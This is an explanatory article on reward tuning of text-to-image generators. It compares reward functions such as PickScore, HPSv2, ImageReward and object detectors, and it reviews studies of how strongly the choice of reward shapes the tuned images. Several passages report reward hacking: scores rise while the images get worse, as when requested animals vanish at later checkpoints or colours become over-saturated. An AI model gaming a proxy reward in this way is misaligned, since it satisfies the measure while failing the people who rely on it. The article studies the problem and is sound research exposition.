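# How much reward-tuned image generators depend on the choice of reward, and whether conservative training reduces that dependence

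## How is an image generator tuned on a reward?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, and it learns to imitate that collection, including the dull and clumsy pictures. Many developers therefore add a second stage, reward tuning, which trains the generator to make images that score higher on a reward function. A reward function is any program that gives an image a number. The number may estimate how much people would like the picture, or it may record whether the picture matches the prompt, for example by showing four apples when the prompt asks for four. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers keep the original training objective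 and supply new example images. Reward tuning makes the score the objective, and it needs no new examples because the generator produces the images to be scored.

### From noise to an image

Most reward-tuned image generators are diffusion or flow models. To train a diffusion model, a program adds a random amount of noise to a real image and has a neural network estimate that noise. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in the estimate. After enough repetitions, the network can separate the noise from the image at any noise level, from faint grain to near-total static.

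Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. The network takes the noise and the prompt and estimates which part to remove. The sampling program removes a little of that part, then feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the network. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps per image with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator. In many versions, each step also adds a little fresh randomness, so the next image is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean the network supplies. Most systems work on a compressed representation of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

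A flow model is trained on mixtures of real images and noise. Let x₀ be a real image, ε a sample of noise, and t a number between 0 and 1. As t grows, the mixture x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε moves in a straight line from image to noise with constant velocity ε − x₀. The network learns to predict this velocity from the mixture, and generation starts at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocities back to t = 0. Many different pairs of image and noise pass through the same mixture, so the network predicts an average of their velocities, and the generated path curves. A flow model therefore usually takes many small steps, as a diffusion model does. It can take them without adding fresh randomness, and then the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the image. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion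 and flow as two forms of one framework.

A consistency model can generate an image in one network evaluation instead of dozens, because it is trained to map every point along a path from noise to image to the image at the path's end. Adding some noise back and running the network once or twice more sharpens the result.

An autoregressive generator builds an image piece by piece instead of gradually removing noise. It usually represents the image as a grid of codes from a fixed visual vocabulary, much as a text is a sequence of words. The network picks the codes one at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the codes already chosen. A decoder then turns the full grid into pixels. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator of this kind, Janus-Pro, on several rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*.

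### Three ways of raising the score

With any generator, a round of tuning usually starts with a batch of prompts. The generator makes images from them, and the reward function scores each image. The next step is to calculate how each of the network's millions or billions of weights should change.

One way to tune an image generator is to send the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps. Each step is a calculation, and a reward function that is itself a neural network adds another at the end. The route from weights to score is therefore one long formula, and the chain rule gives the direction in which each weight should move. DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, works this way. It requires a differentiable reward, one for which a tiny change in the pixels produces a tiny change in the score that the program can compute. Learned models of human preference meet this condition,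 but a program that returns a whole number of objects does not. A differentiable substitute can sometimes be used instead. Clark and colleagues used an object detector's confidence scores as a reward, and they rewrote the JPEG compression algorithm in differentiable form to tune a generator towards images that compress well.

Passing the gradient back through all the steps takes a lot of memory, and it worked worse than passing it through only the last few. On HPSv2, a model of human preference, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.270 before tuning. After tuning, it scored 0.303 when the gradient passed through all 50 steps, 0.350 when it passed through only the last five, and 0.347 with the last step alone. Clark and colleagues traced the difference to gradients that grow out of control as they pass back through more steps.

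Policy gradients avoid differentiating the reward at all. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, and independently *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), treated denoising as a chain of decisions. The situation at each step is the prompt plus the current noisy image, the decision is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward is zero until the last step, when the reward function scores the finished picture. Because each step is a draw from a known normal distribution, the algorithm can compute how probable that draw was and how a change in the weights would alter the probability. In symbols, the gradient of the average reward equals the average of

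(r − b) · ∇ log p,

where r is the image's score, p is the probability of the steps that led to it, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and b is a baseline, often the mean score of a group of images from the same prompt. Suppose eight images of a red car beside a blue bicycle score 0.5 on average. An image with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of +0.4, and the update makes its steps more likely. An image with 0.2 gets −0.3, and its steps become less likely.

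The score enters this formula as a plain number, so the method works with any reward, including a text reader that returns "right" or "wrong". It is less efficient than using the reward's gradient, because a single number carries far less information than a gradient with an entry for every pixel. With a predictor of aesthetic quality as the reward, Clark and colleagues measured their method, which uses the reward's gradient, as more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient algorithms they tested. Policy gradients also need randomness in the steps, so a flow model needs a sampler with noise added back in. They suit autoregressive generators well, because the network already outputs a probability for each code, and an ordinary gradient can't pass through the discrete choice of a code.

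The remaining approach, reward-weighted regression, stays closest to the original training. The generator makes images, the reward function scores them, and the generator trains on them with its usual objective, giving more weight to images with higher scores. Here too, the score is only a weight, so the reward need not be differentiable. In early versions, the original generator made a single fixed set of images for training. Fan and colleagues noted that this often led to over-saturated or unrealistic pictures and suspected that the fixed set was the cause. Their method draws new images from the current generator during tuning.

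Recent forms of reward-weighted regression do the same, and they now differ little from policy gradients. The probability of a finished image under a flow model is too hard to compute, but the model's ordinary training loss gives a bound on it. Passaro and colleagues show that putting this bound into the policy-gradient formula yields reward-weighted regression on fresh samples. The algorithm then assigns the reward to the finished image as a whole instead of to each generation step, and they cite reports of training up to about 50 times faster than with step-by-step methods at comparable reward and image quality. The closely related DiffusionNFT, which *RationalRewards* (2026) uses for its tuning runs, sorts several images generated from one prompt into better and worse, then pushes the generator towards the better ones and away from the worse ones.

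These technical differences affect any comparison of rewards. With policy gradients or reward-weighted regression, a researcher can replace a preference model with an object counter and change nothing else. With DRaFT, the researcher would first need a differentiable substitute for the counter, and that substitute is a somewhat different reward.

### What tuning changes, and what it can spoil

Researchers usually keep a frozen copy of the generator from before reward tuning, called the reference model. They compare the tuned generator with this copy to measure what tuning has changed. Some methods also use the copy during training to limit how much the tuned generator can differ from it.

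Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the reference model's weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices beside them. A layer that computed W₀x from its input x now computes W₀x + BAx, and only the thin matrices A and B change. For a 1,000-by-1,000 layer, which has a million weights, an inner dimension of 8 means training 16,000 numbers. Setting the added part to zero restores the reference model exactly, and Clark and colleagues found that multiplying it by a number between zero and one gives images part-way between the original and the tuned style. But LoRA alone does not guarantee that the tuned model stays close to the reference model. Their DRaFT runs all trained LoRA weights, and tuning on the aesthetic predictor still produced images nearly identical to one another.

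That outcome is a loss of diversity. Diversity here means how much images made from the same prompt differ. Researchers usually measure it as the average distance between pairs of images, computed from a neural network's internal features to approximate differences that people would notice. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor with 40 animal prompts. DRaFT raised the mean aesthetic score from 5.40 to 7.22, while LPIPS, one such distance, fell from 0.65 to 0.46. A policy-gradient method raised the score to 6.83 and lowered LPIPS to 0.48. These LPIPS values cover all images together, so they mix differences within a prompt with differences between prompts. Both results come from the last checkpoint before the runs plainly broke down, and the loss of diversity would presumably have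 been larger later.

A generator can lose diversity while each picture remains good. In reward hacking, the pictures themselves get worse while the training reward meant to measure their quality rises. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as the result of optimising an imperfect proxy for the real goal, and every reward in image generation is such a proxy. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it as scores rising while human viewers judge the images to be worse.

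*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts such as "cat" and "dog". The reward was a small network trained to reproduce the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10. *VARD* (2025) points out that an aesthetic score like this does not depend on the prompt, so an attractive landscape can get the top score even when the user asked for a dog. To catch such mismatches, the 2024 paper used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to check whether each picture contained the requested animal, and set the score to zero if it did not. On a sample of animal pictures, LLaVA's answers matched those of human evaluators perfectly.

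| Stage of tuning | Images without the requested animal, of 400 | Mean score after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0 | 5.79 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 0 | 6.23 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0 | 6.87 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 50 | 6.48 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 389 | 0.20 |

For the first half of the run, the pictures became prettier and still showed the right animal. Then the animals disappeared from most pictures. At the last checkpoint, only 11 of 400 pictures passed the check, and those 11 had an average aesthetic score of about 7.3, well above the original generator's. Someone who watched only the aesthetic score would have seen little wrong. The settings listed for this run include a KL penalty, which penalizes departures from the reference model, so the collapse happened despite some restraint on tuning.

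A generator can easily exploit an aesthetic predictor, because the predictor never receives the prompt. Lee and colleagues checked their aesthetic runs with ImageReward, a reward that does take the prompt into account, but did not tune on it. Under DRaFT the average ImageReward score fell from 0.90 to 0.19, though the three runs differed so widely (a standard deviation of 0.64) that the size of the fall is uncertain. Tuning directly on a reward of this type leads to other errors. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image from a generator tuned on HPSv3, a recent preference model, that has a high score and polished surfaces but gets details of the prompt wrong. The paper lists bright lighting, high contrast and compositions centred on people among the features that standard reward models tend to overrate.

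Each reward leaves out something different, so the choice of reward could greatly affect the tuned generator. A generator's reward sensitivity is how much its quality varies when a developer changes the reward and holds everything else fixed. The two questions are how large this sensitivity is and whether conservative training, which penalises or limits departure from the reference model, reduces it.

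## How do the reward functions differ from one another?

Many reward functions are preference rewards, which are neural networks trained on people's choices between images to predict which one people would prefer. Others are rule-based rewards, which check a stated property, such as the number of apples or the spelling on a sign. Several others score only how good an image looks or only how well it matches the prompt.

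### Scores built on CLIP

Most of the older rewards use CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on captioned images. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. Treated as vectors, the two lists point in similar directions when the sentence describes the image. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between them, so it rises as the image matches the prompt better. It uses no human ratings and predicts human preferences only weakly. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) tested several scores on pairs of images that shared a prompt. CLIP scored the image people preferred higher in 65.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

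The LAION aesthetic predictor feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder into a small additional network. Wu and colleagues trace its training ratings to AVA, a set of scored photographs, and Simulacra, a set of scored generated images. Although it ignores the prompt, the predictor picked the preferred image in 76.8% of their pairs, well ahead of CLIP. This is probably because the two images in each pair came from different generators, and some generators make more attractive pictures whatever the prompt.

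### Learning a score from pairs of images

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learn from comparisons. A person sees two images for the same prompt and picks one. The network gives the images scores s_A and s_B, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns these into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Training reduces the loss −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the choice the person made. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, which gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the network changes little. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the network changes much more, raising B's score and lowering A's.

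The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, so the zero point of a preference reward is arbitrary. The formula also compares only images for the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across different prompts, such as one for a castle and one for a cat.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained PickScore on the choices of 4,375 users of a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one. For a tie, the training target was a probability of one half for each image.

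For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors instead. The images came from several generators and a collection of real photographs. Many of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a database of user-written prompts, and ChatGPT rewrote these as plain sentences.

*ImageReward* (2023) also took its prompts from DiffusionDB. Its annotators rated each image for fidelity, harmlessness and match with the prompt, then ranked the images. The reward uses BLIP, another image-text network, instead of CLIP. CLIP summarises the image and the prompt separately and compares the two summaries. Hong and colleagues note that ImageReward combines image and text features through cross-attention, which can relate individual words to parts of the picture.

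*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) gives the range in which most images score on four of these rewards. The table also lists the aesthetic predictor's nominal scale.

| Reward | Input | Underlying network | Human judgements used in training | Usual score range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION Aesthetic Score | Image | CLIP image encoder | Ratings of single images | 1 to 10 |
| CLIPScore | Image and prompt | CLIP | None | 0 to 1 |
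| PickScore | Image and prompt | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 583,747 comparisons | 20 to 30 |
| HPSv2 | Image and prompt | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 645,090 comparisons | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| ImageReward | Image and prompt | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons | −2 to 2 |

On Wu and colleagues' test pairs, HPSv2 matched people's preferences 83.3% of the time, PickScore 79.8% and ImageReward 74.0%. Two annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. The rewards' scores were inflated because many of the pairs were easy. Annotators agreed on 93.1% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, an older and weaker generator, but on only 65.2% of pairs comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. ImageReward's test set contains only Stable Diffusion images, and there HPSv2 reached 65.7%, ImageReward 65.1% and PickScore 62.9%. Reward tuning resembles this harder test, since it compares images from one generator and often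 from one prompt.

Newer rewards replace CLIP with a multimodal language model, a chatbot-style network that reads both images and text. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes HPSv3 as a Bradley-Terry reward that uses one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and about a million training pairs. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that the reward is 85.4% accurate on HPSv2's test set and 72.8% on PickScore's. It reaches 76.9% on its own, harder test set, beating HPSv2 by 19.3% and PickScore by 17.2%.

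*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) introduced UnifiedReward, a multimodal model that outputs a score directly. It learned jointly to assess generated images and videos and to assess answers to questions about images and videos. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced a successor that reasons step by step before it scores. Training the model to reason this way reportedly improves its scores even when it skips the written reasoning.

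### Detectors, questions and rules

An object detector such as Grounding DINO takes a phrase like "blue bicycle" and draws boxes around the parts of the image that match, each with a confidence value. Hong and colleagues used it to reward images that contain the objects in the prompt. Small choices in how to turn boxes into a reward can have large effects. Clark and colleagues tried a reward that adds up the confidence of every box for "strawberry", and the generator put more and more strawberries into its fruit bowls during tuning. This sum has no built-in limit, unlike a reward for exactly four strawberries.

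GenEval applies stricter rules of this sort. It began as a benchmark of about 550 short prompts, and it uses a detector to help check whether each image has the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. Some categories are much harder than others. In results that Eyring and colleagues list, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.98 on single objects, 0.44 on counting and 0.07 on position. Developers can also use GenEval for training. Hong and colleagues cite Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for flow models that used GenEval and PickScore as rewards.

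For lettering, optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the text in the image, and a rule compares it with the text requested in the prompt. One such rule divides the number of single-letter corrections needed by the length of the requested text, then subtracts the result from 1. A shop sign that should read "OPEN" but reads "OPFN" needs one correction in four letters, so it scores 0.75. Such scores don't depend on the rest of the picture.

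Multimodal models can check a wider range of requests because they can answer questions written in ordinary language. VQAScore uses the probability the model gives to a particular answer, such as "yes" to whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Hong and colleagues also trained with rewards from ORM, a multimodal model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

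Ban and colleagues instead break the prompt into many yes-or-no questions. For "a red car beside a blue bicycle", the questions might be whether there is a car, whether it is red, whether there is a bicycle, whether it is blue, and whether the two are side by side. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. If the bicycle is missing, the questions about its colour and position also count as "no", so a picture of a red car alone scores 2 out of 5. This rule prevents a blue object that isn't a bicycle from earning credit. Qwen3.5-27B, the model they chose to answer the questions, agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions about generated images.

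Checks of this kind often give identical scores to different images. Hong and colleagues scored 202 pairs in which only one image had visible defects. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, ORM in 149 and UnifiedReward in 92, while HPSv2 never did. Ties slow policy-gradient training because when every image from a prompt scores the same, none differs from the average and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

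### How much the prompt counts

A reward that receives the prompt can still give it little weight. Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore with plain CLIP and noticed that PickScore often gave the more attractive image the higher score, sometimes even though it matched the prompt less well. HPSv2's preference for attractive images starts with the instructions to annotators, which were to consider both prompt match and image quality but to favor a clearly more attractive and less distorted image even if its rival fitted the prompt better.

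Public votes show a similar pattern. Ban and colleagues compared commercial generators' rankings on a public voting site with their scores on a demanding checklist. Recraft V4 ranked 29th in the votes but fourth of the 11 tested systems on the checklist, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th in the votes and tenth on the checklist. A preference reward can predict such votes perfectly and still poorly measure whether the image matches the prompt.

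Eyring and colleagues measured these leanings without changing the weights of SD-Turbo, a one-step generator. They adjusted only the starting noise of each image, over 50 optimisation steps, to raise one reward at a time. They then checked whether objects had the colours, shapes and textures in the prompt, and measured the LAION aesthetic score.

| Reward raised | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
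|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.71 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.61 |

ImageReward improved the match with the prompt most but lowered the aesthetic score very slightly. PickScore and HPSv2 raised both, though the aesthetic gains were only about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. ImageReward's lead may be partly an artefact of the measurement, because the benchmark uses BLIP to answer questions about colours, shapes and textures, and ImageReward is a version of BLIP.

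Different rewards also lead to different visual styles. Clark and colleagues found that tuning on HPSv2 generally gave more colourful and less photorealistic pictures. Hong and colleagues also saw vivid, over-saturated colours with HPSv2, while Grounding DINO and ORM gave plainer scenes centred on objects.

Some of these leanings may come from the training prompts. In DiffusionDB, about 15% of prompts name the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a digital art website. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove such style words. They also found that 34.9% of the examples in PickScore's data used prompts that appeared more than 50 times each. Kirstain and colleagues had partly corrected for this by giving examples with frequent prompts less weight in training.

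The two groups also screened out sexual and other unsuitable material differently. Wu and colleagues used an automatic classifier followed by the stricter safety filter of DALL·E 2, a commercial generator. Kirstain and colleagues removed prompts containing phrases from a list and banned users who generated unsuitable images, but they acknowledge that some unsuitable prompts and images remain. This material could in principle influence a generator tuned on PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues did not test this, because they used PickScore to choose among finished images and did not tune a generator on it.

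### Scores on different scales

The same strength of preference can correspond to very different score gaps. PickScore includes a multiplier learned in training, so a gap of 1 between two images means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. HPSv2 uses a similar multiplier during training but leaves it out of the published score. If the multiplier were 100, a gap of 0.01 would mean the same 73% chance. Wu and colleagues multiply the published score by 100 for readability, so their 27 is the same as 0.27 elsewhere.

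HPSv2 scores also fall within a small part of their range. Across the 20 generators in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the average score ran from 0.236 for the weakest to 0.279 for the strongest. Clark and colleagues reached 0.350 by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4, far above all of these averages. Images that score this high are probably unlike most of those that HPSv2's annotators compared.

Adding rewards together without adjusting their scales can give one of them nearly all the influence. Suppose one image scores 22 on PickScore and 0.30 on HPSv2, and another scores 23 and 0.26. The second has the higher sum, 23.26 to 22.30, even though its HPSv2 score is 0.04 lower, which is almost as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest generators in the benchmark.

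Researchers often choose weights by hand to correct for differences in scale. Eyring and colleagues gave PickScore a weight of 0.05 and HPSv2 a weight of 5, while Clark and colleagues gave PickScore 10 and HPSv2 2. These opposite choices probably depend at least partly on whether each group included PickScore's multiplier. Ban and colleagues avoid the problem by standardising each reward before adding them, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation across images from the same prompt. Scale also matters for a single reward because it affects how strongly a given KL penalty restrains the tuning.

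### Rewards that share a backbone

PickScore and HPSv2 differ mainly in the human choices they learned from. Both started from the same backbone (starting network), OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an openly available version of CLIP, and trained it for 4,000 steps in batches of 128 with the same kind of loss. For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues changed only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder, so its earlier layers are identical to the backbone's. If the backbone fails to detect a detail, such as an extra finger, both rewards may fail to detect it too.

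Researchers often tune a generator on one reward and evaluate it with an independent judge, meaning a metric or human rating that played no part in training. When a generator tuned on PickScore also scores higher on HPSv2, its images may have improved, or it may have exploited a weakness that both rewards share because they are built on OpenCLIP. A higher HPSv2 score is therefore weak evidence that the images are better.

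Eyring and colleagues tested whether four rewards overlap by raising three at once and checking whether the fourth also rose. With SD-Turbo, HPSv2 rose for 94.7% of images when it was the one left out, PickScore for 91.1%, ImageReward for 90.3% and CLIPScore for 80.4%. The researchers suggest that HPSv2 and PickScore follow the other rewards more closely because of the shared backbone. The pattern was less clear with another generator, PixArt-α DMD, where CLIPScore rose for 95.1% of images, nearly as often as PickScore and HPSv2.

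The overlap between rewards is also far from complete. When Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on PickScore through the last sampling step, its HPSv2 score rose by 0.018, less than a quarter of the gain from tuning on HPSv2 itself.

Judges with other backbones give stronger evidence that a gain is real, but several rewards use the same or related backbones. The LAION aesthetic predictor also uses a CLIP image encoder. Among the newer rewards, HPSv3 and the judge in Ban and colleagues' checklist both come from the Qwen family of models. An object detector or a human rater has less in common with PickScore than HPSv2 does, so a gain measured by either is less likely to come from a shared error.

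## How much do the images change when only the reward changes?

To measure reward sensitivity, a researcher tunes several copies of one generator, each on a different reward, and keeps everything else the same. Several judges then score every copy. Tuning on a reward such as HPSv2 almost inevitably raises scores on that reward, so the researcher leaves out each copy's score on its own reward. For each judge, the range of the remaining scores, from lowest to highest, indicates how much the choice of reward affected that judge's scores.

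In 2023, Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2, using the same 45 animal prompts for each. They trained two versions per reward, one for photographs and one for paintings, because the rewards behave differently on the two. Images made from the same random seed looked quite different from one reward to the next. The model tuned on HPSv2 also applied its style to other subjects, although its training prompts named only animals. Clark and colleagues compared the images by eye, so the experiment shows that the style changed, but not whether quality differed. A later paper compares four rewards using ROCM, a method for tuning consistency models that also limits how far the tuning can go.

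### A full table for one task

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan et al., 2025) measured both rows and columns for inpainting, which means filling a masked region of an image so that it fits the prompt and the surrounding picture. The study used nine rewards and two generators, the diffusion model BrushNet and the flow model FLUX.1 Fill. For each masked image, the generator made 16 candidate fillings and a reward scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became a training pair.

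The generators then learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(−β[(L_w − L_w,ref) − (L_l − L_l,ref)]),

where L_w and L_l are the generator's ordinary training losses on the preferred and the rejected image, "ref" marks the reference model's losses on the same images, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the generator improves on the reference model more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. A larger β, the penalty strength, restrains the learning more.

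DPO suits this comparison because it uses only how a reward ranks the candidates, so the rewards' different scales do not matter. Shen and colleagues also used the same β (2,000), learning rate (10⁻⁷) and number of training steps (2,000) for every reward.

The next table shows some of their results for BrushNet on BrushBench, an inpainting benchmark. The last column shows scores from the multimodal model GPT-4, which gives each picture up to 40 points for aesthetic quality, 30 for coherent structure and 30 for matching the prompt and context. The HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100 and the ImageReward scores apparently by 10.

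| Reward that chose the pairs | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 6.425 | 12.72 | 22.13 | 27.51 | 79.4 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | – | 12.99 | 22.22 | 27.59 | 81.6 |
| ImageReward | 6.462 | – | 22.15 | 27.67 | 80.3 |
| PickScore | 6.454 | 12.89 | – | 27.32 | 82.7 |
| HPSv2 | 6.476 | 12.89 | 22.14 | – | 79.9 |
| Range across rewards | 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 2.8 |

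PickScore and HPSv2 are not interchangeable, even though they share a backbone. A model trained on choices made with PickScore scored lower on HPSv2 than the untuned model, but GPT-4 rated it highest.

The columns use different units, so a range of 0.35 on HPSv2 can't be compared directly with a range of 2.8 on GPT-4. A range is more informative when compared with the gain over the untuned model, or with the range in the same column after a different kind of training. Each of the four reward columns also leaves out the copy tuned on that reward, so each compares a different set of three. Only GPT-4 scores all four copies, and an outside judge of this kind gives the cleanest comparison.

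Across all nine rewards, GPT-4's scores for BrushNet range from 78.9 when it is tuned with VQAScore to 82.7 with PickScore, a difference of 3.8 points. PickScore improved on the untuned model by 3.3 points, while VQAScore made it slightly worse, so for this generator the choice of reward mattered at least as much as whether it was tuned. For FLUX.1 Fill, the difference was only 0.8 points, from 83.9 with VQAScore to 84.7 with HPSv2.

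Random error accounts for part of any range of scores, and nine scores usually span a wider range than three. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, reports standard deviations of about 0.4 points for GPT-4's scores of both untuned generators on BrushBench. If nine equally good models each had a random error of that size, their scores would typically span about 1.2 points. BrushNet's range of 3.8 points is far wider than that, but FLUX.1 Fill's range of 0.8 points could be due to random error alone.

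On EditBench, the other benchmark, the ranges were 2.6 points for BrushNet and 1.4 for FLUX.1 Fill. Noise alone could produce ranges of about 3.4 and 1.4. Only one of the four comparisons shows a clear effect of the reward. The other three are inconclusive because the published scores may be averages over several evaluations, which would make their errors smaller. The deviations also appear to come from repeated scoring, so they would not include the noise that repeated training adds.

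In another control, the models were trained on pairs whose preferred image was picked at random. The score GPT-4 gave then fell by 0.2 points for BrushNet and 0.4 for FLUX.1 Fill. Since random pairs carry no preference, the 0.4-point drop suggests that about half of FLUX.1 Fill's range could be due to chance.

A narrow range can also mean that training barely changed the generator. At the common settings, the best single reward raised FLUX.1 Fill's GPT-4 score by less than a point. When Yuan and colleagues trained it on pairs chosen by average rank under all nine rewards, it scored 84.6 at the common settings and 87.6 at a learning rate a hundred times higher. The narrow range at the low learning rate doesn't show how much results would have differed among the nine rewards at the higher one.

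### Bright pictures and plain ones

Switching between HPSv2 and PickScore visibly changes the images. BrushNet produced bright, crowded fillings in vivid colours when trained on choices made with HPSv2, and dimmer, simpler, more muted ones when trained on those made with PickScore. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate brightness, composition and colour, then repeated the test with Qwen3-VL, another multimodal model. The table shows how much higher the HPSv2 version scored than the PickScore version.

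| Generator | Judge | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | GPT-4 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| BrushNet | Qwen3-VL | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | GPT-4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

For each generator, the gap has the same direction whether GPT-4 or Qwen3-VL is the judge, and both judges' scores show a much larger gap for BrushNet. But Qwen3-VL's gaps for BrushNet are between a fifth and a third of GPT-4's, so measured reward sensitivity depends partly on the judge's scale.

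The training settings may also explain some of the gap. In runs with separately chosen settings, Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for HPSv2 on BrushNet and 10⁻⁷ for PickScore, with β at 4,000 and 2,000 respectively. If the rated pictures came from those runs, the settings changed along with the reward. Researchers can isolate the effect of the reward by keeping the settings identical, though those settings may suit some rewards badly. Using the best settings for each reward is closer to what a developer would do, but it mixes the effects of the reward and the settings.

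To find where the biases came from, Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 image pairs from each reward's training data and had GPT-4 rate the images on the same three qualities. In HPSv2's data, the images people chose scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were at most about a quarter of a point in either direction. This could explain why HPSv2 favours bright and vivid pictures. It explains less about PickScore, whose data show almost no preference either way, though images tuned with a neutral reward would still look muted beside those tuned with HPSv2.

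The same bias can help one generator and harm another. Shen and colleagues found that training with HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vivid pictures too bright and their colours unnatural, but improved FLUX.1 Fill's plainer pictures. GPT-4's scores on BrushBench follow this pattern. Training with PickScore scored 2.8 points higher than training with HPSv2 on BrushNet and 0.5 points lower on FLUX.1 Fill, although the smaller gap is within the noise.

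The difference between rewards also depends on how long training lasts. As Shen and colleagues added training data chosen by HPSv2, scores from four reward models rose, but scores from GPT-4 fell markedly in the later stages. Data chosen by PickScore continued to help, so the difference between the two rewards was smaller earlier in training.

GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. On 500 pairs of inpainted images, it agreed with human volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. It predicts people's choices only a little better than they do, so its main advantage here is that no generator was trained on it.

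### A preference model, a detector and a prompt checker

The nine inpainting rewards were mostly preference models or general measures of how well an image matches its text. Hong and colleagues compared rewards that differ more from one another, using the autoregressive generator Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters (1B and 7B). They tuned it on HPSv2, on the object detector Grounding DINO, on the prompt checker ORM, and on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together. They trained for about 3,000 steps on the same prompts and measured the results with eight metrics.

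Each reward mainly improved the metrics that resemble it. Training the 1B model on HPSv2 raised its HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered its Grounding DINO and ORM scores. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved the score for the reward used, but worsened HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a model that rates image quality. No reward consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or UnifiedReward. The mixture of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO gave smaller, steadier gains on both kinds of metric, but the images still looked over-saturated.

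The stopping point mattered here too. Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPSv2 run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. After that, even the reward being maximised no longer reliably measured progress.

Changing the reward altered colour and composition a great deal, but all the tuned versions made images with broken structure, whether the reward was a preference model, a detector, a prompt checker or the mixture. Examples include misshapen tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

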